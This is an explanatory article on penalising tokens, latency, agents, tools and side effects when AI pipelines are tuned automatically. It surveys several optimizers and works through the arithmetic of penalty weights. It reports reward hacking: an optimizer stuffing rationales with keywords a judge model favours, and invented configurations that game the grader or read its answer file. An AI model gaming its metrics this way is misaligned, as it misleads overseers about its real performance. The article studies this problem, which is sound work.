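# Cost, resource and scope penalties in the automatic tuning of AI pipelines

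## What is being tuned, and why add a penalty?

An AI pipeline is a system of one or more AI models together with the prompts, tools, permissions and control code around them. A modest example is an assistant that reads a customer's message, looks up the order in a database, drafts a reply and passes the draft to a second model for checking. Engineers have mostly tuned such systems by hand, but in recent years researchers have written software to do it automatically. The software tries many versions of a pipeline on a set of test tasks, scores each one and keeps the best. Some of this software also subtracts an amount, called a penalty, from a version's score for what it uses or changes. The penalty may apply to computing, calls to outside tools, permissions, or side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task did not require.

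Most pipelines are built around large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or fragments of words). Providers usually bill by the token, so token counts are a convenient measure of what a pipeline costs to run.

### What the search may change

The part of a pipeline that surrounds the model has no settled name, and papers call it a "harness", "scaffold" or "workflow". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 tuning methods, describes the whole system as a graph. Each node performs one operation, such as calling a language model, searching documents or calling a tool, and each edge carries the output of one node to another. Some methods keep the graph fixed and rewrite only the contents of the nodes, mainly the prompts. Others also add, delete and rewire nodes, so they tune the number of agents (models that work in a loop, calling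 a tool, reading the result and calling the next) as well.

A configuration is one complete setting of everything the search may change. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) list four parts: the workflow that connects the models, the tools switched on for each agent, a token budget for each agent, and the prompt instructions. Even a small system has many configurations. Their example has three agents, five possible workflows, three on/off tools for each of two agents, and three budget levels per agent, which makes 5 × (2³)² × 3³ = 8,640 configurations before counting prompts. Twenty candidate prompts raise the number above 100,000. The choice of model multiplies it again. *SCOPE* (2026) considers a system of N modules that can each run on any of M models, which gives Mᴺ possible assignments.

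Where the search may edit program code, nobody can count the options at all. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a test of how well language models tune other models' pipelines, sorted the edits they saw into eight kinds:

- the prompt
- the management of context (what the model has in front of it at each step)
- the cap on steps
- the rules for retries and timeouts
- the descriptions of tools
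- the extraction of the final answer
- the retrieval of documents
- the amount of reasoning the model does

These parts interact, which is one argument for searching over whole configurations instead of adding improvements one at a time. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) added published techniques to a coding agent by hand. The agent solved 15 of 89 tasks with all the add-ons off and 17 with the best bundle. Adding a self-evaluation step to that bundle reduced the total to 13, and adding three more techniques reduced it to 12. One cause was a feature that compressed tool outputs and cached the compressed version, so another feature later retrieved truncated text.

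Every search also has limits on what it can change. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) lets candidate pipelines rewrite prompts, switch between models, retry and filter outputs, but a code checker rejects any candidate that imports networking or file-system libraries outside a short approved list. Ursekar and colleagues do not let the search change the grader, the task data or the choice of model. These limits affect scope, which is the range of data, systems and actions that a pipeline uses or may use. A search cannot widen an access right that it cannot edit, so a penalty on that right would have no effect.

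### One round of search

The optimizer is the procedure that proposes configurations, has them scored and keeps the best. In much 2026 work, it is itself a language model with a code editor. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop in enough detail to follow.

Hong and colleagues start from a simple working pipeline and run it five times on about a hundred validation tasks. In each round, the program randomly picks a parent from the five best configurations so far, favouring those with high scores and those that have seldom been parents before. A coding agent reads the parent's code, along with the scores and logs of earlier attempts, and writes a complete new version. That version runs five times on the same validation tasks. The benchmark's grader marks each outcome between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the candidate's score. The program archives the code,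 score and logs even if the change made things worse, because the agent can use failed attempts in later rounds. After 15 rounds, Hong and colleagues take the configuration with the highest validation score and measure it on test tasks that were not used in the search.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to repair, four edits turned the starting pipeline into the winner. They added retrieval from the project's history, a fix for interpreter compatibility, lookup of code by symbol name, and compaction of oversized patches. The validation score rose from 67.6% to 79.2%. On the unseen test tasks, the winner scored 75.4%, compared with 67.1% for the starting pipeline.

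Other optimizers are stricter about which candidate they accept as the new best. Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, also keep every candidate in an archive, but they designate one as the incumbent and replace it only after extra confirmation trials and a promotion test. Their results support this caution. One challenger raised the mean score on four validation tasks from 0.375 to 0.725, but when they replayed it against the baseline on the full pool of twelve tasks, each solved two. Similarly, Ursekar and colleagues found that in 115 of 162 runs, the final candidate scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score in its search. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and noise of this size can easily hide the effect of a small penalty.

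### The penalised objective

Hong and colleagues rank candidates by task score alone. With penalties, the quantity to maximise takes the general form

J(c) = M(c) − Σₖ λₖ Pₖ(c)

Here c is a configuration. M(c) is the main metric, the measured score for task success, usually averaged over the test tasks. It is a proxy for the quality people want and may differ from it. Each Pₖ(c) is a penalised quantity, such as the mean number of tokens per task or the number of tools with permission to write to a database, and k indexes these quantities. The weight λₖ, zero or greater, is how much M must rise to offset one more unit of Pₖ. J(c) is M(c) minus the weighted penalties, and the optimizer keeps the configuration with the highest J. If every weight is zero, J equals M and the search is an ordinary one without penalties.

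The weight on a penalty determines how much accuracy a given saving is worth, and someone has to choose it. Mukherjee and Tanjim rank candidates by accuracy plus a safety score minus a token penalty, which they set so that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy. Replacing the safety bonus with an equal penalty for lack of safety would produce the same ranking, because the two differ only by a constant. Across seven kinds of task, their tuned pipelines averaged 53.9% accuracy at 672 tokens per example, compared with 54.2% at 2,229 tokens for pipelines from DSPy, an older prompt optimizer. With safety left aside, the token penalty subtracts 0.7 points from the first result and 2.2 from the second, so Mukherjee and Tanjim's slightly less accurate pipelines rank higher, by 53.2 to 52.0.

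Subtracting a penalty from the score is one of several ways to account for cost. *SCOPE* sets a minimum quality and looks for the cheapest assignment of models that meets it. The designer has to choose that minimum but doesn't have to decide how much quality to trade for a given saving. A cap rules out any configuration that exceeds a fixed limit on cost or resource use, whatever its score. Caps and penalties are often used together. For example, Mukherjee and Tanjim also run their candidates under hard limits of 100,000 tokens and 200 model calls.

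### Search cost, running cost and weight training

The word "cost" has two meanings in this literature. Search cost covers the resources the optimizer consumes before anyone uses the result. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) expresses the main part of it as K × N × r task executions, for K candidates, N tasks and r repeats. The SWE-bench search of Hong and colleagues, with 15 candidates plus the starting pipeline, 100 tasks and five repeats, requires up to 8,000 executions. Running the coding agent that writes the candidates adds to the search cost. *Task-CoEvolve* reduces the number of executions by testing each candidate on only a subset of the tasks.

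Running cost is the cost per task of using the chosen configuration after the search ends. The SWE-bench winner costs about $0.17 per task, against $0.57 for Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, on the same underlying model. Search cost and running cost trade off against each other, and *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) measures the trade-off as a payback count, the number of later runs needed to recover a one-time outlay. If the candidates here cost about as much per task as the winner did, the 8,000 executions came to roughly $1,400, which a saving of $0.40 per task relative to Codex would recover after about 3,500 tasks.

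The penalties in J(c) apply to the cost of running a pipeline. Limiting search cost does not replace them, because a short search can still choose a pipeline that is expensive to run. Ursekar and colleagues limited the number of evaluations and the tokens that candidates could use during the search, but scored the final candidates only on task success. On three of their four benchmarks, optimizers with larger gains tended to produce pipelines that used more tokens per task, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. The fourth benchmark showed no relation.

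Weight training is a separate activity in which developers adjust the numbers inside a model's network. These numbers are called weights, but they are unrelated to λ. Developers can subtract penalties from the reward here too, but this changes the model itself, and so affects its behaviour in every pipeline that uses it. Hong and colleagues, Mukherjee and Tanjim, and Seyoum and Mittur change only what surrounds the language model, leaving its weights untouched. Other methods fall between these two approaches. Taparia and colleagues keep the language model frozen but use a penalised reward to train a small controller network that picks a configuration for each query, and some methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues train the model that designs the pipelines.

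The distinction matters because much of what researchers know about penalties comes from trained agents. This includes research on impact measures, which are formulas that penalise an agent for how much it changes the world or its own power over the world. Training makes a long series of small adjustments, whereas the pipeline searches described here compare roughly a dozen to several hundred finished candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares weight training with selection among outputs and with prompt tuning, observes that the behaviour an algorithm discovers depends on its search procedure and budget. Results from trained agents are therefore only suggestive for pipeline search.

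### Money and safety

The most obvious reason for a penalty is cost. Lee and colleagues warn that methods that can restructure a pipeline often don't limit its complexity, which leaves resource use at run time unbounded. Taparia and colleagues report that rewarding correctness alone leads to over-provisioning, because their controller learns to allocate the maximum. For example, in one run in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 tuned a pipeline that answers questions about documents, and the score did not discourage extra attempts. Its first new version made three parallel attempts at every question, and after some back and forth, the last version it tried made six.

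Such growth is common but not inevitable. Hong and colleagues also left cost out of their objective, and their winning pipelines were cheaper to run than the starting ones on four of six benchmarks. On the other two they were more expensive, in one case by more than a factor of three. Some edits that raise the score also remove waste, and a search without penalties keeps those edits too. But it does not favor the cheaper of two configurations with equal scores.

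The second reason is safety. A pipeline with many tools, broad permissions and a large compute allowance can do more damage when it errs or when an attacker takes control of it. A penalty on each of these is meant to keep pipelines small and narrow. If a task only requires reading one calendar, a configuration that asks for administrator rights over the whole workspace should score lower than one that asks only to read that calendar. Nobody would have to foresee each dangerous expansion, because any expansion would lower the score unless it improved performance enough to offset the penalty.

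The worry is that the search will find exploits, which are ways of raising the main metric without raising the quality it stands for. Definitions vary a little. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behaviour that raises the measured score while lowering the true one, whereas *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an exploit may also leave true quality unchanged. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) explains why searches find exploits: if manipulating the grader is easier than doing the task, manipulation is a workable strategy even if no one asks for it.

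*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimizer tuning a defect-detection pipeline. A second language model graded the written rationales and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every rationale opened with a stock preamble full of those keywords. The score rose, but the pipeline's precision in finding defects did not improve. Such a preamble takes a few dozen tokens, while a careful second reading of the material might take thousands. A token penalty would barely affect the preamble but would weigh heavily on the second reading, so it could tilt the search towards the exploit.

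## Which costs do current optimizers charge for?

Nearly all the penalised objectives now in use penalise token use. In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey that applies economic theory to language-model agents, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that tokens are both the unit of billing and a common measure of how hard a task was. Token counts also come with every model call, so an optimizer can total a pipeline's token use without extra instruments. Some optimizers also penalise running time, agents or tools.

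Most of the methods below, like that of Taparia and colleagues, use a penalised reward to train a model to pick a pipeline for each query. Papers use different letters for the penalty weight, but all the formulas here use λ.

### One price for the whole pipeline

The simplest case has a single penalty. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, introduced a method called MaAS, in which a small controller network assembles a pipeline in up to four layers. For each layer the controller picks one or more ready-made components, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between several agents. It can also pick an early exit, which ends the construction. Training minimises the average of

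−p + λC

where p is the probability that the pipeline answers correctly and C is its token cost. This is the same as maximising p − λC, the general form with one penalty.

In practice the training step works with shares instead of raw amounts. For each query the controller draws four pipelines, and each one gets the weight

m = (its share of the four pipelines' total p) − λ × (its share of their total cost)

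Training then makes pipelines with a high m more likely. Zhang and colleagues used values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01, so token use has very little effect on m. For example, if all four pipelines answer correctly, but one uses 70% of the tokens and the others use 10% each, then with λ = 0.01 the first gets 0.25 − 0.007 = 0.243 and the others get 0.249. If only one of the four is correct, it gets about 1 and the rest get about 0, regardless of token use. The penalty is therefore little more than a tie-breaker. It also doesn't detect waste that all four share, because four pipelines that use the same number of tokens get the same penalty whether that number is high or low.

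Even so, when Zhang and colleagues removed the cost term, the cost per query rose by 37% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 49% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed at 92.9% on HumanEval and fell slightly on MATH, from 51.8% to 51.2%. Small differences in m can add up over many training steps, and here they seem to have removed spending that did not improve accuracy. The early exit mattered about as much as the cost term, since a penalty can save money only if the search space contains a cheaper option. Without the early exit, costs rose by 65% on HumanEval and 21% on MATH, because the controller could no longer stop building when a query was easy.

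Other methods use the same form. In *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared their method with twelve others, including Puppeteer, which subtracts a compute cost from final task success, and EvoMAS, which subtracts a cost term from accuracy on the training tasks. They also found a bug in RAAS, a successor to MaAS, that shows how much such objectives depend on the main metric. RAAS looked for the correct answers in a data field that their datasets did not have, so every candidate scored zero and the controller optimised cost alone. Xu and colleagues fixed the bug before making their comparison.

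### Adding up tokens, turns and searches

With several penalties, somebody has to put them on a common scale. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAO-ARAG*, faced this problem in a system that answers questions with the help of a search engine. A planner, itself a language model with 7 billion parameters, chooses among components that split a question into sub-questions, rewrite it, search, select documents, write an answer or merge partial answers. Splitting a question leads to further turns, in which the planner designs a pipeline for each sub-question. The reward for each turn is

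R = F1 − λ(T + U + S) − V

F1 measures the word overlap between the final answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. T penalises token use, U penalises extra turns, and S is a fixed penalty of 1 if the pipeline uses the search engine at all. V penalises a pipeline that is malformed and cannot run.

T, U and S have very different ranges in their natural units. The most expensive combination of components costs about $0.0006 in tokens, while extra turns range up to four and the search charge is 0 or 1. In a plain sum, the token cost would barely affect the total. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the token cost by that $0.0006, so that T runs from 0 to 1, and counted each extra turn as 0.25, so that four turns also make 1.

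The rescaling puts the three penalties in the same range, which also sets their relative weights. One search is now penalized as much as the token use of the pipeline that uses the most tokens, or as much as four extra turns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that converting all three into money would give different proportions, but they chose to treat the three as equally important.

That choice penalizes searching heavily. At λ = 0.2, a pipeline that searches loses 0.20, so the search has to raise the expected F1 by 20 points to offset the penalty. In the paper's baselines, adding a plain search step to the same answering model raised F1 by 8 points on Natural Questions, which contains simple factual questions, and by 7 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For an average question of this sort, the gain from searching exceeds the penalty only if λ is below about 0.08.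 This fits what Chen and colleagues found when they varied λ. Above 0.2, answer quality fell rapidly, which they attribute to the planner producing pipelines that were too simple. The results also fluctuated from one value of λ to the next, and they name the crude equal weighting as a possible cause.

The headline results come from runs with λ = 0, which means no cost penalty was applied. The trained planner reached an average F1 of 52.9 over seven datasets, compared with 49.8 for the best rival. Training also raised its token cost by about 70% and its average number of searches per question from 1.7 to 2.3. On Natural Questions, the planner searched for fewer than half of the questions before training. After training, it searched once for every question, including those the model could have answered from memory.

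### Charging each step for its own cost

A penalty on the whole pipeline does not identify which part wasted the money. Suppose one agent solves a problem and a second agent only repeats the answer. The pipeline succeeds, so both agents get credit for the success, minus a small deduction that they share. Xu and colleagues designed their method, ASPO, to separate the two. It builds a pipeline step by step, with up to five layers and up to two new components after each existing one, and it gives every addition a return of its own:

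G(a) = r(a) + 0.95 × Ḡ − λΔC(a)

Here a is one addition to the pipeline and r(a) is how much it improved the answer. Xu and colleagues measure an answer's quality by its task score plus its similarity to a reference solution. Ḡ is the average return of the additions that build on a, so a can earn credit for preparing a later improvement. ΔC(a) is the extra cost of a alone, in tokens or arithmetic operations. Stopping has a return of zero, so the agent that only repeats an answer does worse than stopping, with a return of −λΔC, even though the pipeline as a whole succeeded.

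On MATH, average answer quality rose at every layer of ASPO's pipelines. In MaAS pipelines it rose through the fourth layer, but the fifth used more tokens and slightly lowered quality on average. The two methods also differ in how they choose training questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalizing cost at each step. When Xu and colleagues replaced the step-level returns with one reward for the whole pipeline, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points over three benchmarks, but that change affected how quality was credited as well as how cost was penalized.

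They also varied λ on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the pipeline's program passes all the tests.

| λ | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92.7% | $0.65 |
| 0.01 (default) | 90.0% | $0.51 |
| 0.05 | 83.6% | $0.36 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.01 saved $0.14 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Raising it to 0.05 saved another $0.15 but lowered accuracy by a further 6.4 points, because the savings that did little harm to accuracy had run out and the penalty was now removing useful steps. The test set has only 110 problems, so the first drop amounts to three problems and could be partly noise (at the default weight, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.5 points). The second drop amounts to seven problems and is harder to attribute to chance.

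The dollar figures from the sweep mostly measure the cost of the search and give little information about how far the penalty reduces the cost of running the finished system. At the default weight, $0.46 of the $0.51 went on training and only $0.05 on running the finished system over the test problems. Training consists largely of running the pipelines that the method proposes, so a heavier penalty makes the search itself cheaper.

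### Running time

A pipeline can use more tokens without taking longer. Three agents that take four seconds each need twelve seconds if they run one after another but only four if they run in parallel, though all three still use tokens. A penalty on latency, the time a user waits, therefore does little to limit the number of agents as long as they can run in parallel.

*Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) makes this time the main objective, for pipelines that serve the same kind of request again and again, such as customer support. The running time of a pipeline G is the length of its slowest path from start to finish:

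T(G) = max over paths P of Σ tₖ

where the sum covers the agents on path P and tₖ is the time that agent k takes. The method, called LAWA, minimises T(G) on the condition that task performance does not fall below that of the starting pipeline. Like *SCOPE*, it puts a floor under quality and has no λ. The search removes agents or lets two consecutive agents run at the same time, and both kinds of edit can only shorten the slowest path or leave it as it is. A trained predictor estimates the performance of each candidate, which spares the search from running it.

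On seven benchmarks, LAWA's pipelines were the fastest on six and almost tied for fastest on the other. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, they took 7.3 seconds per question, compared with 9.5 seconds for pipelines from AFlow, a search that optimizes only accuracy. Both got 96% of the answers right. LAWA also cut 2 to 9 seconds from the running time of pipelines that other methods had produced, without lowering their mean accuracy. Cuts this large suggest that searches that ignore time leave a good deal of avoidable waiting in their pipelines. Most automatic methods ignore time, according to *Optimize Once, Execute Fast*.

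### Agents and tools

SHIFT, which Sagar, Li and colleagues at Google and Arizona State University present in *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026), has the longest list of penalties. It starts every query with a single agent that has no tools. It can then make up to ten changes from a list of 40, each of which adds an agent such as a planner or a critic, adds an instruction, or grants a tool. A small language model called the architect guides the search. One part of it proposes changes, and another predicts how good the resulting pipeline would be. The search compares candidates by these predictions and runs only the pipeline it finally picks.

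During training, Sagar and colleagues do run candidates and give each run the reward

R = 1.5u − 0.5 − Σₖ λₖrₖ

where u is the task score, 1 for success and 0 for failure on tasks without partial marks. Each rₖ lies between 0 and 1. The last column of the table divides the weight by 1.5, which gives the largest loss in the chance of success that the charge could offset.

| Charged quantity | rₖ | λₖ | Equivalent in chance of success |
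|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, t | t / (t + ρ) | 0.15 | 10 points |
| Latency in seconds, l | l / (l + σ) | 0.10 | 6.7 points |
| Timeout | 1 if the run times out | 0.15 | 10 points |
| Distinct types of tool granted, n | n / 6, at most 1 | 0.10 | 6.7 points |
| Agents, N | (N − 1) / 7, at most 1 | 0.08 | 5.3 points |

The constants ρ and σ adjust the scale to each benchmark. For GSM8K, ρ is 30,000 tokens. For OfficeQA, a set of questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins, it is 1.5 million, so the penalty on the first tokens is fifty times smaller. On both benchmarks, the penalty for each additional token shrinks as token use grows. A GSM8K pipeline that uses 30,000 tokens loses 0.075. Doubling that to 60,000 adds only 0.025, and the total token penalty can never exceed 0.15. The penalty therefore discourages the first expansion much more than the tenth. It could not restrain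 a pipeline whose token use kept growing, which would take a cap or a penalty that doesn't level off.

The tool penalty is unusual in that it applies to scope rather than consumption. It counts the types of tool a pipeline may use, whether or not it uses them. Each type adds 0.017 to the penalty, which a 1.1 percentage point improvement in the chance of success would offset. A calculator adds as much as running Python code or searching the web, so the penalty does not account for how much damage a tool could do. It also excludes tools that a benchmark requires, such as the file reader for OfficeQA. Because it counts types, giving a second agent a tool that the first already has does not increase the penalty.

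### What the reward guarantees

Sagar and colleagues chose the weights so that no successful run can score below a failed one. The five weights add up to 0.58, which is the most that a run can lose. A success starts from 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so its R lies between 0.42 and 1. A failure starts from −0.5, so its R lies between −1.08 and −0.5. The training procedure cuts off anything below −1 and maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 1, called the utility:

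z = (R + 1) / 2

A success therefore has a utility of at least (0.42 + 1) / 2 = 0.71, and a failure has at most (−0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. When success and failure are the only outcomes, the penalties can change the order of two successful runs or two failed ones, but they can never rank a failure above a success. But on tasks with partial marks, two runs whose scores differ by less than 0.58 / 1.5 = 0.39 can change places if the better one's penalties are large enough.

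A pipeline that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails is in a similar position. If it succeeds with probability p and its penalties add up to P, its average utility is about

0.25 + 0.75p − P/2

so a cheap pipeline can beat a more reliable one on average, even though each of its failures ranks below every success. The training runs contain an example. On HotpotQA, pipelines with four or more agents answered 84% of questions correctly and single agents 76%, but the larger pipelines used 13 times as many tokens and had a slightly lower average utility. The part of the architect that predicts utility learns from exactly these numbers, so it can come to favour the less accurate design. The guarantee covers individual runs, while the choice of a pipeline for a new query depends on a predicted average.

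### Did the pipelines shrink?

Extra pipeline structure brings almost no benefit on GSM8K, so waste is easy to see there. In the training runs, single agents solved 98.2% of the problems, while pipelines with four or more agents solved 98.4% and used about 19 times as many tokens. The comparison is observational, because the search chose which pipelines to run on which problems, but single agents left hardly any room for improvement.

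Suppose a single agent without tools solves a problem with 2,000 tokens, and a team of four agents with four types of tool solves the same problem with 38,000. Leaving latency aside, the penalty is 0.01 for the single agent and 0.18 for the team. This gives utilities of about 1.00 and 0.91, so the reward clearly favours the single agent. Sagar and colleagues measured an average gap of the same size, 0.09, between one agent and four or more.

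Training nevertheless added roles to the pipelines. On GSM8K, the share of pipelines with a planner, an agent that breaks the problem into steps for the others, rose from 42% in the first round of training to 90% in the last. Researchers, which gather information, also became more common, while reasoners became rarer. The paper reports shares for four roles (planner, researcher, reasoner and critic), which add up to an average of 1.9 of these roles per pipeline in the first round and 2.3 in the last. This average rose on all six benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 0.6 roles. It rose more on GSM8K, where extra agents are useless, than on OfficeQA, where pipelines with four or more agents succeeded six times as often as single agents.

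One possible reason is that only one of the architect's two trained parts learns directly from the penalties. The part that predicts utility trains on the penalised reward. The part that proposes changes trains on how often the search visited each option, so the penalties affect it only indirectly, and it may reinforce patterns from early in training. A separate test is consistent with this. Sagar and colleagues applied the architect they had trained on GSM8K to harder mathematics problems, with a different language model in the pipeline. The pipelines used about 8,000 tokens per problem with both trained parts, and about 5,600 when uniform proposals replaced the trained ones and the trained predictions were kept. Accuracy was also higher with the trained proposals, at 83.6% compared with 81.2%.

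How the finished system picks its pipeline matters even more. In SHIFT-search mode, it runs the pipeline at the end of the search's most-visited path. In SHIFT-value mode, it takes up to five candidates from the same kind of search and runs the one with the highest predicted utility. On GSM8K, SHIFT-value kept to one or two agents for nearly every question and used about a tenth of the tokens, scoring 97.7% compared with 98.2% for SHIFT-search. The same training run can therefore produce large or small pipelines, depending on whether the final choice directly uses the predicted utility, which includes the penalty.

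Across all six benchmarks, SHIFT-value used a third as many tokens as SHIFT-search and averaged 74.5% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for SHIFT-search. It still mostly built teams of four or more agents for spreadsheet tasks and for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance with web search and files. Most of the loss in accuracy came from OfficeQA, where SHIFT-value sent some questions to a single agent and scored 39%, while SHIFT-search scored 59%. OfficeQA has only 41 test questions, so this gap amounts to about eight questions.

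A third mode applies the predictions too early in the search. It adds one component at a time and stops as soon as no single addition raises the predicted utility. This was by far the cheapest mode, but its average accuracy fell to 60%. A search that looks only one step ahead can reject a planner, because the planner uses tokens as soon as it is added but may improve results only once there are other agents to follow its plan.

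None of this isolates the effect of the penalties. Sagar and colleagues' ablations restrict the kinds of change available or replace parts of the architect, but do not vary the weights. The evidence from MaAS is cleaner because Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without the cost term.

### What goes uncharged

The table lists the objectives discussed so far, along with the token penalty of Mukherjee and Tanjim from the previous section.

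| Method | Tokens or compute | Time | Agents | Tools | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Tanjim | yes | no | no | no | no |
| MaAS (Zhang and colleagues) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| MAO-ARAG (Chen and colleagues) | yes | extra turns | no | flat charge for searching | no |
| ASPO (Xu and colleagues) | yes, by the step | no | no | no | no |
| LAWA (*Optimize Once, Execute Fast*) | no | yes, as the main objective | no | no | no |
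| SHIFT (Sagar and colleagues) | yes | latency and timeouts | yes | types granted | no |

Most optimizers that consider cost penalize token use, and penalties for time are fairly common. MAO-ARAG penalizes the use of search, applying the penalty when a pipeline includes a search. Only SHIFT penalizes what a pipeline is allowed to do, with a small penalty that is the same for every tool.

No objective in the table penalizes side effects. In SHIFT's spreadsheet tasks, the grader checks whether the finished workbook matches a reference. A pipeline that also overwrote an unrelated file would get the same reward, provided it used no more tokens, time, agents or types of tool. This is probably partly because side effects are harder to measure. Token counts and running times appear in the logs of any run, but to penalize a side effect, somebody has to record the state of the files, databases or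 accounts before and after the run and decide which changes the task required. Most benchmarks in these papers pose mathematics, programming or factual questions and grade only the answer, so their scores don't include this information.

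## When does a penalty change which configuration wins?

A penalty changes the result of a search only if it puts another configuration ahead of the one that would otherwise win. This depends on the differences in the two configurations' measured scores and costs, and on the weight λ.

### The exchange rate

Take a configuration c and a costlier one, d. With a single penalised quantity P, the optimizer prefers d if

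M(d) − λP(d) > M(c) − λP(c)

Collecting the scores on one side and the costs on the other gives

M(d) − M(c) > λ × [P(d) − P(c)]

The costlier configuration wins only if its gain in measured score exceeds λ times its extra cost. The weight is therefore an exchange rate between cost and score. The break-even weight for the pair is

λ* = [M(d) − M(c)] / [P(d) − P(c)]

The optimizer picks d when the penalty weight is below λ* and c when it is above. At Mukherjee and Tanjim's penalty of one percentage point per 1,000 tokens, an extra checking step that uses 3,000 tokens per example must raise accuracy by more than three points to stay in the pipeline.

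The rule uses only the differences between candidates, so no weight can remove waste that they all share. The weight λ also depends on the units. An engineer who switches from counting tokens to counting thousands of tokens has to multiply λ by 1,000 to keep the same trade-off.

With several penalties, the right-hand side becomes the sum of λₖ[Pₖ(d) − Pₖ(c)], so a decrease in one penalised quantity can offset an increase in another. Suppose every 1,000 tokens subtracts one point from the score and each permission to write to a database subtracts two. A configuration that saves 2,500 tokens can add a write permission and still come out half a point ahead with no gain in accuracy. To prevent this, a designer has to limit permissions separately. Designers can also cap the total penalty, as Sagar and colleagues did in SHIFT by making all the penalties together smaller than the gap between a success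 and a failure.

The rule uses measured scores, so noise in the scores also makes the break-even weight λ* noisy. If two configurations succeed on 80 and 86 of 100 tasks in independent runs, the difference is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5. Lowering the difference by one standard error reduces λ* to about a tenth of its estimated value, and raising it by one standard error nearly doubles λ*.

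### Five invented configurations

The example below is invented, and its numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The cost is in arbitrary units and could represent tokens, tool calls or permissions. "Honest" means the measured score reflects real quality. C might open every answer with keywords that the grader rewards, while D might use many attempts and broad permissions to find the grader's answer file. Z returns nothing and still gets a tenth of the marks, because doing nothing is the right response in some tasks.

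| Configuration | Measured score | Cost | J at λ = 0.02 | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: narrow and honest | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −1.20 |
| B: broad and honest | 0.86 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −7.14 |
| C: cheap exploit | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| D: costly exploit | 0.95 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.15 | −15.05 |
| Z: does nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C after a repair of the metric | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.60 |

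If we leave the last row aside for now, D wins when there is no penalty. It scores 0.07 more than C but costs 7.5 more, so C overtakes it once the penalty weight λ passes 0.07 / 7.5, or about 0.0093. C then wins until λ reaches 0.78 / 0.5 = 1.56, above which doing nothing is best.

A never wins while C is present, because C has a higher score and a lower cost, and so ranks above A at any penalty weight of zero or more. The penalty has replaced D, a high-cost exploit, with C, a low-cost one. This may still be worth something, since C is less dangerous to run than D if the cost counts permissions, but the work is no better done. Someone who sees only the scores and costs in the search log would get no warning, because C looks better than A on both.

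Suppose that engineers repair the metric so that C's trick no longer works and C scores 0.40. D's exploit still works, and D still wins without a penalty. D leads A by 0.15 at an extra cost of 7, so A overtakes it at λ = 0.15 / 7, or about 0.0214. A then wins until λ = 0.70, where the penalty on its cost of 1 equals its lead of 0.70 over Z. Above that, Z wins. C never wins, because it loses to A at any weight below 0.8 and to Z at any weight above 0.6.

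After the repair, the penalty does what its designer hoped. The metric still ranks the costly exploit first, and a weight anywhere between 0.0214 and 0.70 rejects it in favour of honest work. For an honest configuration h, a costlier exploit e that scores higher, and a configuration z that does nothing, the weight has to satisfy

[M(e) − M(h)] / [P(e) − P(h)] < λ < [M(h) − M(z)] / [P(h) − P(z)]

This range can be empty. If D cost 1.2 instead of 8, A would beat it only at weights above 0.75, but A loses to doing nothing at weights of 0.70 or more. And if the exploit costs no more than the honest configuration, as with C before the repair, no weight will make the honest configuration win.

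Raising the weight cannot bring A back either, because a higher weight never leads to a costlier winner. To see why, suppose c wins at weight λ₁ and d wins at a higher weight λ₂. Then

M(c) − λ₁P(c) ≥ M(d) − λ₁P(d)

M(d) − λ₂P(d) ≥ M(c) − λ₂P(c)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the scores and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)[P(c) − P(d)] ≥ 0, so P(d) is no greater than P(c). Once C wins, increasing λ can only replace it with a configuration that has a lower P, which in the example is Z.

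### The Pareto frontier

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good in both score and cost and better in at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Moving along the frontier either raises both score and cost or lowers both.

Before the repair, C dominates both A and B, so the frontier consists of Z, C and D. A single low-cost exploit thus removes every honest configuration that does any work from the frontier. After the repair, all five configurations are on the frontier, because each increase in cost (0, 0.5, 1, 4, 8) comes with a higher score (0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.86, 0.95).

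After the repair, the weighted sum M − λP still picks only Z, A or D. B beats A only if λ is below 0.06 / 3 = 0.02, and beats D only if λ is above 0.09 / 4 = 0.0225. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so B never wins.

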